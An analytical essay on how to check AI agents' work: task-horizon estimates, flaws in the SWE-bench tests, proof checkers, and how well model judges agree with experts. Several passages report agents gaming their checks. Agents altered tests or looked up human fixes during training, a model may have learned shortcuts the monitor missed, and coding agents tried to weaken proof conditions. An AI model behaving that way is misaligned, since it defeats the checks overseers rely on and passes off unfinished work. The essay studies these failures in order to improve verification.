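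Such an adjustment can make a large difference at 80% success. If, for example, 15% of requests were impossible, a perfect agent would succeed on only 85%, and an agent would have to complete 94% of the possible requests to reach 80% overall. If success fell with task length as steeply as it does between OpenAI's two groups of tasks in October, the agent would complete 94% of possible requests only on tasks about an eighth as long as those where it completes 80% of them.

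The adjusted figure better measures what agents can do, but the unadjusted one is probably better for deciding how much work to check, because a bad result needs catching even when an ambiguous request caused it.

OpenAI's headline figures allow a rough check on Naam's. A logistic curve of the kind METR uses can pass through both success rates for a given month, treating the two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a scale of doublings. It gives these horizons:

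| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because this calculation doesn't account for impossible tasks and extrapolates from tasks lasting hours to tasks lasting minutes. But it shows that an agent can complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks and still have an 80% horizon well under half an hour.

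### How much of the gap is real

Part of the gap may come from how people estimate a task's length. METR's timings come from skilled people who are new to the project, while an expert in the particular field may be much faster, by up to ten times according to estimates Naam cites. OpenAI's September post refers only to the time a human would take, so it is unclear whether its estimates are for such an expert. If they are, and the full factor of ten applies, the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps shrink to about threefold and fourfold. At METR's current pace, agents would close those in six or seven months.

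Ordinary errors in METR's human timings are too small to explain the whole difference. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons treating human times as uncertain rather than exact. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would lengthen or shorten the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would widen Naam's gap.

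Naam's comparison also rests on an extrapolation. From METR's chart, he reads an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, 15 times his figure for OpenAI. This comparison is also imperfect because Mythos is the older system, but it suggests that the choice of benchmark figure considerably affects the size of the gap.

The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. If they keep the hardest work for themselves, the rate overstates how well agents would do on all of the work. If they hand over harder tasks as agents improve, the rate rises more slowly than the agents' ability. According to iXBT, OpenAI warned that the mix of tasks may have changed over time, and the September post described higher-level and longer tasks becoming more common.

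The mix of tasks could also have shifted in the other direction. Between January and August, agents' output grew notably in technical help and in monitoring runs, the two types of work with the highest success rates in the November data. In a hypothetical example, half of the tasks are monitoring and half are code for running finished models, and the average success rate is 52%. If monitoring grew to three quarters of the tasks, the average would rise to about 66% even if the agents had not improved. OpenAI would need to publish success rates for a fixed mix of tasks to separate changes in the mix from improvements in the agents.

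### Growth at 50% and at 80%

A horizon can be much shorter on real work than on METR's tasks and still grow just as fast. Naam accepts that exponential growth makes up for large differences in level, since a hundredfold gap takes only about seven doublings to cover. His stronger claim is that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

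The rough calculation from OpenAI's figures supports him for the 80% horizon but not for the 50% horizon. Between March and October, the 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold, a doubling time of five months, not far from METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon grew by only about 30%, and at that pace it would double in around 19 months.

There are three possible reasons why the 80% figure isn't higher. Impossible requests and broken tools limit the success rate, however good the agents are. Researchers may have started to include harder tasks of the same length. Or agents may still make unpredictable mistakes on short, messy jobs, which would be the most worrying explanation for anyone hoping to review less. OpenAI's published averages are consistent with all three explanations.

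In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, METR's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the growth rate on METR's own tasks looks much more certain than the exact horizons. METR may have used stronger people to time the harder tasks, and this possible bias remains untested. The reanalysis also cannot show whether horizons grow at the same rate on work outside METR's suite.

Oversight coverage depends more on high success rates than on the 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon is the better guide, agents' ability to attempt longer real tasks is growing faster than their reliability on short ones, and the need for checking grows with the amount of work people give them.

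### METR's judgment tasks

METR's November update includes some tasks that no program can score. Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then judged. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Press accounts by Newsroom America and Faisal report that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. They also report that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation-design task, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These judgments seem to conflict, but both could be true if the bar was lower than what METR would need to use an evaluation in its own research. In that case, models have improved at designing evaluations but have not yet produced one that METR's staff find useful.

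Such results are hard to turn into a trend because there are few judgment tasks and experts' ratings do not convert into hours as METR's pass rates do. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. The human completion times in the new suite are also mostly estimates, according to Faisal.

The philosophy task is relevant to verification because it involves scoring arguments, which is a judge's job. When the quality of work depends on its reasoning, a model that is worse than people at judging arguments cannot simply replace an expert reviewer.

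Staff at AI companies also still see a need for human judgment. OpenAI's researchers told the company that they were still better than its models at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. They credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, although one pre-training specialist doubted that the human advantage would last long. Infobae reports that Anthropic staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions. Staff at both companies may overrate their own contributions, but their views agree with METR's results.

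### The share of work with a checkable outcome

None of these figures measures how much work an automated verifier could check. Nearly all of METR's earlier tasks were designed to have outcomes that one could check, and OpenAI removed tasks with uncertain outcomes before calculating its success rates. The share it removed would be a useful first estimate of how much real agent work is hard to check, but the September post does not give it.

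The checkable share is probably higher for the work agents do now than for research as a whole. At the start of 2026, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category of agent output at OpenAI, and it has grown since. High-level planning was still a minimal part of agent output in August. People still mostly delegate work that could be tested, even if nobody has written the tests. As they delegate more planning and judgment, the checkable share could fall even as agents improve.

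Longer tasks may also lower the share of work that can be checked automatically, because a long project is more likely to contain at least one decision that no program can assess. In an invented example where each hour of work has a 2% chance of including such a decision, about 98% of one-hour tasks would be fully checkable, compared with 85% of eight-hour tasks and 45% of 40-hour tasks. Splitting a long project into parts would let automated checks cover most of it, but someone would still have to find the decisions that need human review.

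## Tests and formal proofs

Most benchmarks for coding agents, like most of METR's tasks, use tests to check whether the work is correct. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes tests as partial specifications that a computer can run. Programming is unusually well suited to this kind of check because an agent can work on a separate copy of the project, version control lists every line it changed, and people can often undo a bad change.

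### How a test suite reaches a verdict

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is a bug report or request that someone has already dealt with, and the tests come from that person's change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that some tests fail on the old code and pass on a correct repair, while others, known as regression tests, pass on both. The agent gets the problem description and the old code but not the tests, and its repair counts only if every test passes.

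Writing the tests takes skill, but it only has to be done once. METR's *Research Update* (2025) notes that tests are reusable and need no manual review. A company can score a new model on the same suite the day training ends.

A test suite accepts wrong code when no test covers the fault, and it rejects correct code when a test checks for something the task didn't require. Correct code can also fail because a missing software package, a memory limit or an unavailable service stops a test from running properly. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends recording such cases separately from real failures. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 SWE-bench problems because they do not run reliably on its systems. If a suite had 50 tests that all had to pass, and each failed by accident in 1% of runs, a correct repair would fail the suite about 40% of the time.

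More varied tests reduce false acceptance. The survey describes a method that rewrites the task in logically equivalent forms and checks whether the answer still holds. This exposes programs that only list the answers to cases they have seen. But each added test can be wrong or too strict, so a larger suite tends to reject more good work.

Coded checks also work outside programming. In *Veritas* (2026), a coding agent writes a verifier for another agent's task before anyone has attempted it. Where possible, the verifier compares the state of the system before and after the work, and it uses the record of the agent's steps only for what the state cannot show. If no available evidence could show whether the agent met a requirement, the verifier marks that requirement as unchecked instead of inventing a criterion, so human reviewers can see what they still have to check.

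### OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and keeping 500 that looked sound. Three engineers reviewed each problem, so the benchmark should have had good tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems in the set that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these problems, and another team checked any fault they reported.

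They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the task left open. For example, one task was to write a program that reads Python's type hints, and its tests imported a function named "get_annotation", which the description didn't mention. A working solution with a differently named function would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One description included only a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. A further 5.1% had other faults.

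The 59.4% fault rate applies to problems that a strong model often failed, so it overstates the rate for the whole benchmark. About 82 problems were faulty, or 16% of the 500, which is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. A model that solved every problem except these 82 would score about 84%, compared with the best published score of 80.9% at the time of the audit.

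OpenAI audited problems that o3 had failed, so it was likely to find tests that reject good work and unlikely to find tests that accept bad work. When a problem's tests were too easy, o3 would usually have passed them, and the problem would not have been audited.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged nearly impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had introduced a parameter of that name. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the benchmark's solutions or problem texts word for word. Passing a test from memory, like looking up the repairs as Qwen's model did, is poor evidence of a model's own ability.

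OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covers the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. After agents investigated, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). A separate group of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

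This audit found both false rejections and false acceptances. The engineers identified weak tests, which let incomplete work pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in only 4.1%. This gap suggests that agents repairing test suites by themselves would miss many probable false acceptances. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number of broken tasks may be higher.

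The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. By the engineers' count, only 65.9% of the tasks are sound, so at least 14 points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. Weak tests could explain up to 9.4 of those points. The other five would have to come from tasks with other faults, such as tests that reject much correct work. The models may have passed those tasks by guessing the hidden requirement or because they had memorized it.

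### Passing tests and being fit to merge

Even sound tests cover only part of what a project's maintainers want. In August 2025 METR compared test results with its own reviews of code written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 18 tasks came from two large open-source projects and had taken the human developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the hidden tests in 38% of runs (±19 points). METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand and found none that a maintainer could have merged as it stood.

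Only four of those 15 changes had passed the tests. One of the four had a fault in its main function. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting or similar problems. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a change that had passed, about a third of the time the original work took. The tests saved the reviewer some effort but could not replace the review. Both projects have strict standards, and a small internal tool might not need the same documentation.

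METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale with real maintainers. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. The changes covered 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the strongest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

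The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted 68% of them. METR used this rate to adjust for how much maintainers' decisions vary. After the adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. The models' success rate was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests. The maintainers rejected some changes for their style, and others because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

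METR's figures also give a rough false acceptance rate, if the maintainers' decisions count as correct. The five models passed the tests in 265 of 475 attempts, or 56%. Without the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 35 points lower, at about 21%. That leaves 79% of attempts unfit to merge, and the tests passed about 44% of those. With the adjustment, the false acceptance rate is nearer 35%. Both rates are far too high for a company that wants to merge whatever passes and tolerates errors in at most 5% of what it merges.

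The tests seldom rejected valid work. Maintainers reviewed a sample of failed changes covering 27 problems and found one problem where the tests had done so. This does not contradict OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI selected problems that a strong model kept failing.

It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Success by the maintainers' standard rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than success on the tests, but the difference mostly disappears when METR includes only the best models of their time. METR also warns against reading the result as a limit on the agents' ability. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their changes after a review. The maintainers also could not run the projects' usual automated checks. Better instructions could probably fix many of the style problems, and newer models may do better even without such instructions.

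### Qwen's four verifiers

The comparison of verifiers in *The Verification Horizon* uses the term faithfulness for how much of the user's intent a verdict reflects, and robustness for how hard the verifier is to fool. A third quality, scalability, is whether it can produce verdicts cheaply enough for training. The Qwen Team tried four verifiers on different kinds of work:

| Work | Verifier | Weakness |
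|---|---|---|
| Repairing existing code | Test suite | Agents looked up existing solutions or altered tests |
| Building web pages | Model judge with a rubric | Agents wrote longer and longer code to raise their scores |
| Daily work with engineers | The users' replies | Most replies were neutral |
| Building whole projects | Agent that inspects the code | It often read the code without running it |

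For web pages, the team improved the judge by giving it recordings of a program clicking, scrolling and filling in forms. Scores rose during training, and the code stopped getting longer because extra code that changed nothing on the screen no longer raised the score.

Users know best what they wanted, but their replies are hard to use. One team collected more than 125,000 work sessions from engineers at its company and had a model label each user reply. About 77% were neutral, 20% negative and 3.5% positive. Training on these labels raised the success rate on an internal benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%. Still, a user who moves on to the next request may not have noticed a fault yet, so the absence of a complaint is weak evidence that the work is right.

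For whole projects, the team measured its inspecting agent against each project's original tests, although it thinks these tests can't fully cover such projects. Using Claude Opus 4.7, the agent picked the best of up to four versions for 70% of the tasks.

The best-known result concerns shortcuts in code repair. The team added a monitor to reinforcement learning that searched each run for suspicious steps, such as opening the original human fix, and reduced the reward when it found one. These are the averages for models trained with and without it, on three versions of SWE-bench:

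| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed with no detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |

The first row is the sum of the other two. The model trained without the monitor scores almost eight points higher on the tests but did far less of the work in the intended way, so anyone choosing by test scores alone would pick the wrong model.

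The 0.6% covers only the shortcuts that the monitor recognises. Training penalised the model for using those shortcuts, so it may have learned others, and a pass that used an unknown shortcut would count as clean. An evaluation by people who didn't help build the monitor, or one in an environment with no solutions to find, would give a better idea of how many shortcuts remain.

### Fixed checks and stronger agents

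The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as a model grows more capable, so developers must keep rebuilding their verifiers. Its training runs support part of this conclusion. Without the monitor, the test pass rate stayed high late in training while the share of clean passes fell sharply. The team also had to keep adding patterns to the monitor as the model found new shortcuts.

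The evidence is narrower than the conclusion because the published comparison is between a monitor that the team kept updating and no monitor at all. A comparison with a fixed monitor would test the claim more directly. The claim is also about checks used as training rewards, which give a model thousands of chances to learn what passes. An agent has much less opportunity to learn this when a company that did not train it tests only its finished work.

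This pressure also exists outside training. An agent that can retry until it passes is in effect searching for a weakness in the check, even if it doesn't intend to. Suppose a test suite passes 5% of wrong attempts and the agent cannot solve the problem. After 20 independent attempts, there is a 64% chance that at least one wrong attempt has passed. An agent with access to the test files may not need to search. The *Survey on RLOps* lists agents that alter tests or replace the checking code. Developers can prevent this by keeping both out of the agent's reach.

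The Qwen Team also cites Rice's theorem, a 1953 result, to support its view. The theorem shows that no general procedure can decide every interesting question about what an arbitrary program does. People can still prove that a particular program is correct, and a fixed procedure can check the proof. Proof checkers are therefore a partial exception to the team's claim, although the statements people ask them to check can be wrong.

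### The Bun port

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, shows how much work a good existing test suite can support. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The main account of this success is Sumner's own *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). He discloses there that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he did much of the translation with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic sells.

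Bun's old version had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes Sumner's estimate that a small team would need a full year to rewrite it. Vanek reports in *Bun's million-line Rust rewrite is now mainline* that the new version passed 99.8% of the tests within six days, and that Sumner merged it on 14 May 2026 with just over a million added lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year, to read that much code, so line-by-line human review cannot have been the main safeguard.

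*Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, one observer's analysis of the project's history, shows that the agents typically recorded a change every nine seconds. Compiling the program takes minutes, so they wrote most changes without building it first. Checking ran separately and more slowly. The analysis attributes 88 changes to Sumner's own computer, including decisions about architecture, test settings and the final merge. Besides tests, the automated checks included trial runs and adversarial review, in which reviewers look for faults in the work (Willison, 2026).

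The Rust compiler also acted as a verifier. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* attributes a large share of Bun's earlier bugs to memory errors, such as using memory after releasing it. Ordinary Rust code with such an error does not compile. But programmers can mark blocks of code as unsafe, where the compiler permits operations it cannot check. Vanek cites a count of 13,000 unsafe blocks in the new version, while a count reposted in the forum thread *AI and Rust triggers* found 10,428, spread over about half of the Rust files. These counts indicate how much of the program lacks the protection that was a main reason for the rewrite, not how many bugs it has, since unsafe code can be correct.

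In July, Willison found the Rust version running inside Claude Code, which meant it was running on millions of devices. That is reassuring, but this use mostly tests the parts of Bun that Claude Code needs. Bun's own users had so far received the Rust version only as a preview.

A port is about the best case for tests, because the old program already defines the right behaviour. Wherever the two programs differ, the new one is probably wrong. Agents can also translate many files in parallel and use the failing tests to find the remaining work, so the job is more like METR's thousand one-hour problems than a single year-long task. A new product of the same size would have no old version to compare with, and someone would have to write the tests along with the program.

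### What a proof checker guarantees

Tests check particular inputs. A formal proof can cover every possible input, provided that someone first writes the requirement in a precise language. For the login page from the first section, the requirement might be:

for every user u and every password p: login(u, p) succeeds ⇔ p = stored(u)

The symbol ⇔ means "exactly when", so a login must succeed if the password matches the stored one and fail otherwise. An agent then writes the login code and a proof that the code satisfies this statement. The proof checker, a fixed program, checks that each step follows from the definitions and the earlier steps. This check does not depend on how the agent found the proof or whether the agent is trustworthy. A more capable agent can find harder proofs, but it cannot get an invalid one accepted unless the checker has a bug.

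Now suppose the system stores an empty password for accounts whose owners have not yet chosen one. Anyone could log in to those accounts by leaving the field blank, and the statement would still hold, because the blank entry equals the stored one. The proof is valid even though the original bug remains. Adding the condition that p is not empty would fix this case, but someone has to think of it. The checker guarantees that the code meets the statement, but only a person who knows what the login page is for can tell whether the statement is complete.

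Proof checkers can also reject a correct program because it lacks a proof, and finding a proof for a large program can be much harder than writing the program.

The agent must not be able to change the statement it is proving. In experiments reported in *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (2026), coding agents set up formal checks for parts of larger programs, and some tried to modify conditions the developers had written. Weakening a condition is often the easiest way to make a proof succeed. The paper proposes formal safeguards that are independent of the agents, so nobody has to rely on the agents' reasoning.

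Mathematics suits proof checking better than most software does because its claims are already precise, but much mathematical work still comes without a formal proof. OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, and only some included proofs in Lean, a language with its own proof checker. When a manuscript has a Lean proof, a mathematician can concentrate on whether the formal statement and its definitions match the claimed theorem. Reviewing the other manuscripts could take experts far more time because someone has to follow the whole argument.

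### FormalJudge and agent behaviour

*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) applies formal methods to agents' actions, such as booking a trip, rather than to the code they write. A language model splits the user's request into small factual questions and answers them from the record of the agent's actions, while a program reads prices, dates and similar fields directly. The model then writes the rules in Dafny, a language for programs with proofs, and the Z3 solver determines whether the facts satisfy them all.

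In one example, a user asks for a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that, if the trip involves a flight, the hotel stay must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March. The solver accepts the $750 total and correctly rejects the dates. But the model's formal version of the rule is looser than the user's, because it requires the stay to start on or after the day of arrival. A stay from 18 March would pass, leaving the traveller without a hotel for two nights.

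Zhou and colleagues report that FormalJudge improves on a plain model judge by an average of 16.6%. The accuracies they publish for seven agents on three benchmarks give a slightly higher average gain, about 17.7 percentage points. The gain was about 28 points on detecting deception, 16 on unsafe behaviour and nine on everyday tasks such as travel and food orders. On the everyday tasks, FormalJudge still gave the wrong verdict in 18% to 36% of cases, depending on the agent.

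A majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, rather than human experts, determined which verdicts counted as correct. Each model judged every case three times. Claude Opus 4.5 was also the judge in the main experiment, both alone and within FormalJudge. The results therefore show that FormalJudge agrees with a panel of leading models more closely than Claude Opus 4.5 alone does, and they would not reveal mistakes that those models share.

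The formal proof itself is also unlikely to account for the gain. A judge that wrote ordinary Python checks scored about 11 points lower than FormalJudge on average. Zhou and colleagues argue that Python checks only specific cases while Dafny can prove a property for all inputs, but a finished trip is a specific case. Once the model has determined that the total is $750 and the limit is $800, Python and Z3 will give the same answer. The difference more likely comes from how FormalJudge divides the request into questions and extracts the facts, so a Python version with the same questions might do as well.

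FormalJudge can also help agents correct their work. When agents on the safety benchmark saw which rules they had broken and tried again, Claude Opus 4.5 improved its score from 70.7% to 99.8% in three rounds, while Qwen-7B, a much smaller model, improved only from 30.8% to 49.4%. An agent that can read the exact rules can also satisfy a faulty one, such as the hotel rule, without doing what the user wanted. According to Zhou and colleagues, most of FormalJudge's remaining errors occur when a language model turns the request into rules or extracts facts from the record.

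## Do model judges agree with human experts?

Software tests and formal proofs are poorly suited to checking whether a market report is clear or a slide deck is useful. An organisation that receives such work from an agent can pay an expert to review it or use a model judge. The usual argument for using a model judge is that its verdicts agree with those of experts.

### Building a model judge

A model judge usually starts from a rubric, which can be very detailed. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's benchmark of professional tasks that depend on drawings, scans and charts. Experts wrote an average of 71 criteria per task, each specifying a value, tolerance or property that the finished file should have. Because the rubric contains the expected answers, the judge can mark an engineer's calculation without seeing the drawings it is based on.

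Other judges get a reference answer separately. *TimeSage-EV* (Yao, Kong and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to analyse official statistics, such as diesel prices or climate readings, using only what was available before a cutoff. For questions that the numbers alone cannot settle, the reference answer comes from the official report for that period, which the agent cannot see.

The prompt sets the judge's task and the answers it may give. To check coverage, Yao and colleagues give their judge one required fact and the agent's report, and allow it to answer only yes, partial or no. To check faithfulness, the judge splits the report into at most ten single-fact claims and compares each with the reference material. For writing quality, it gets an example of a good report, lists of what to look for and what to avoid, and an instruction to ignore factual errors. A program then converts the answers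 into scores.

A judge can follow its rubric perfectly and still give a bad report a decent mark. In one of TimeSage-EV's published examples, an agent reporting on crop stocks got four of five answers wrong, but its report scored about 67 overall. It got 87.5 for quality, and 100 for faithfulness because the material supported each claim. An expert using the same rubric might well have given the same marks, so agreement between the judge and the expert would not reveal the problem.

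Developers calibrate a judge by comparing its decisions with human labels. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) is a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations. Two physicians decided whether a model's answer met each criterion, and a further review settled their disagreements. The developers compared candidate judges with these labels and measured whether each judge scored too high or too low. If a judge is too lenient, developers can change the prompt, the model or the passing score, but they then need fresh labels to check whether the change worked.

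A rule for accepting a judge can be too lenient. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compares its judge with three chief physicians by macro F1, an accuracy score that weights met and unmet criteria equally. The judge is acceptable if its score reaches the physicians' lower quartile, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their average. Smaller studies have wider intervals, so the second condition is easier to meet when there is less evidence about the judge.

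### Why 90% agreement can hide a weak judge

Suppose an agent completes 100 runs, of which 80 are right. A lenient judge passes all 80, along with 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so it gives the correct verdict on 90 runs. Much of this agreement could arise by chance. The judge passes 90% of the runs and 80% are right, so random verdicts at those rates would match 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). That gives a kappa of:

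κ = (0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.62

This judge has a false acceptance rate of 50%, and 10 of the 90 runs it accepts (11%) are wrong, even though its kappa is above 0.6, a level researchers often call substantial agreement.

A stricter judge might reject all 20 wrong runs and 10 of the right ones. It would also agree with the correct verdict on 90 runs, with a kappa of about 0.74. None of the work it accepted would be wrong, but ten good runs would go back to the agent or to a person. An organisation that tolerates errors in up to 5% of accepted work could use the strict judge but not the lenient one. Both judges have the same 90% agreement rate, so that figure would not help it choose.

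Agreement also rises when the agent improves. If 95 of the 100 runs were right and the lenient judge still passed half of the wrong ones, it would agree with the correct verdict 97.5% of the time but be no better at spotting mistakes.

### Where the claim of human-level agreement came from

Zheng and colleagues made an early claim that model judges agree with people in 2023, when they introduced MT-Bench, a benchmark for chatbots. When comparing two chatbots' answers, their GPT-4 judge chose the same one as human voters more than 80% of the time, according to *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025). People agreed with each other at about the same rate, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). *Can LLMs Grade Short-Answer Reading Comprehension Questions* (2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with the reference marks for students'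 answers more closely than expert raters did when there were three possible marks.

MT-Bench measured which chat reply people preferred, which is quite different from whether a day's work is correct. But its method of comparison was sound. A fair test compares how often the judge agrees with an expert to how often two experts agree with each other, using the same items and the same measure.

A model judge's agreement with experts needs to be compared with how well experts agree with each other, which varies widely. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), three people marking exam answers reached an intraclass correlation of 0.949, where 1 means identical marks. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), three evaluators with a background in tax law reached only 0.367, and all three agreed on just 3 of 20 statements. A judge that agreed moderately well with experts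 would therefore do much worse than the human markers on the Linux exam, but about as well as the human evaluators on German tax law.

Researchers can also make a judge look better than the experts by comparing it with their majority vote. Suppose three experts and a judge are each right on 85% of items and make their mistakes independently. Any two experts agree on about 75% of items. The majority is right on about 94%, so the judge agrees with it on about 81%, although the judge is no more accurate than each expert. SteuerLLM compared its judge's scores for 59 statements with the evaluators' average scores and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Averaging removes some of each evaluator's error, so this result doesn't show that the judge is more reliable than a single evaluator.

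### GDPval and its successor

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, was an early fair test on real kinds of work. Its tasks take an experienced professional seven hours on average and produce work such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. Experts compared a model's version with a human's without being told which was which, and each comparison took more than an hour. The researchers also trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons.

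A preference for the model's work scored 1, a tie 0.5 and a preference for the human's work 0. Agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a tie and a preference for either side count as half agreement. The grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. These figures exclude 12 of the 220 tasks that the grader often could not mark or was unlikely to mark reliably, for instance because they required internet access.

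The five-point gap is larger than it looks, because two people choosing at random would agree half the time. If each comparison had one right answer, and the experts and the grader made mistakes independently, experts who agree 70.8% of the time would each be right about 82% of the time. The grader would be right about 74% of the time, so it would make nearly 50% more mistakes than an expert. But these comparisons are partly a matter of taste, so some may not have a right answer.

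MKA applies the same agreement measure to a newer judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The judge looks at the finished files and can run code on them, so it is partly an investigating verifier. On 50 tasks, three experts marked each criterion independently. The judge agreed with an expert 96.2% of the time (kappa 0.91), and experts agreed with each other 99.8% of the time.

GDPval and MKA set different tasks, so the rise from 66% to 96% doesn't show that judges improved that much in a year. GDPval's graders decided which of two documents was better overall, while MKA's decided whether a document contained a particular figure. Singh and colleagues say that near-unanimous agreement among experts is to be expected with criteria this objective. They also describe the judge as reaching 96.4% of the human level, which makes the gap look small. Two experts disagreed on about 0.2% of verdicts, and the judge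 disagreed with an expert on 3.8%, roughly 19 times as often. In GDPval, the automated grader disagreed with experts only about a fifth more often than experts disagreed with each other.

MKA also reports that the judge passed 7.1% of the criteria that most experts failed and failed 2.1% of those that most experts passed. Many of the false passes came from leniency in borderline cases, such as giving credit for a correct value that appeared in the file even though the agent's final answer was different.

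These rates apply to single criteria, but an organisation has to accept or reject a whole document. If there are 71 criteria and the judge's errors are independent, a flawless document would pass every criterion only about 22% of the time. Errors probably cluster, so the figure may be higher. Singh and colleagues report weighted averages rather than the share of tasks that pass every criterion, partly because a single wrong verdict could fail an entire task. Averages are adequate for comparing agents, but they don't show which documents can go to a client unread.

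### Physicians and business instructors

HealthBench includes 60,896 published verdicts from 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion, according to Borgohain and Mariathas. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Because they marked about 77% of criteria as met, two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only about 0.4.

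HealthBench found that a GPT-4.1 judge agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, with both rates ranging from 55% to 75% across the areas tested. On 52 cases from the same data, however, the later JHealthBench-L reports macro F1 scores of 0.667 to 0.674 for its English-language judges, below the 0.728 between physicians. The size of the gap is uncertain with so few cases, but the newer judges evidently did not exceed the level of agreement between physicians.

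Results in business subjects were similar. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) found that 40% of the judge's scores fell within ten percentage points of a human grader's, while two human graders came that close 46.7% of the time. The judge was also 6.4 points more lenient on average.

A judge with this sort of bias can still rank models correctly. *MedPsy* (2026) scored medical models on HealthBench with three different judges. One judge gave the highest scores throughout and another the lowest, but the order of the models hardly changed. A consistent ranking is good enough for choosing a model but less useful for accepting individual answers, because the same answer could pass with one judge and fail with another.

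### Web agents

AgentRewardBench (Lù and colleagues) tested whether 12 model judges could match experts' verdicts on agents' work. The experts decided whether each of 1,302 recorded runs had succeeded. The runs came from four models attempting five sets of web tasks, such as shopping or updating a company's IT records. No judge's precision exceeded 70%, which means that at least 30% of the runs each judge passed had failed according to the experts.

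Precision depends on how often the agents succeed, so it doesn't directly measure how well a judge spots mistakes. The published success rates make it possible to work out the error rates of one of the best judges, based on GPT-4o, on three of the five sets:

| | WebArena | VisualWebArena | WorkArena++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded, according to experts | 38% | 29% | 15% |
| Precision | 70% | 63% | 63% |
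| False acceptance rate | 24% | 20% | 6% |
| False rejection rate | 11% | 14% | 44% |
| Agreement with experts | 81% | 82% | 89% |
| Kappa | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

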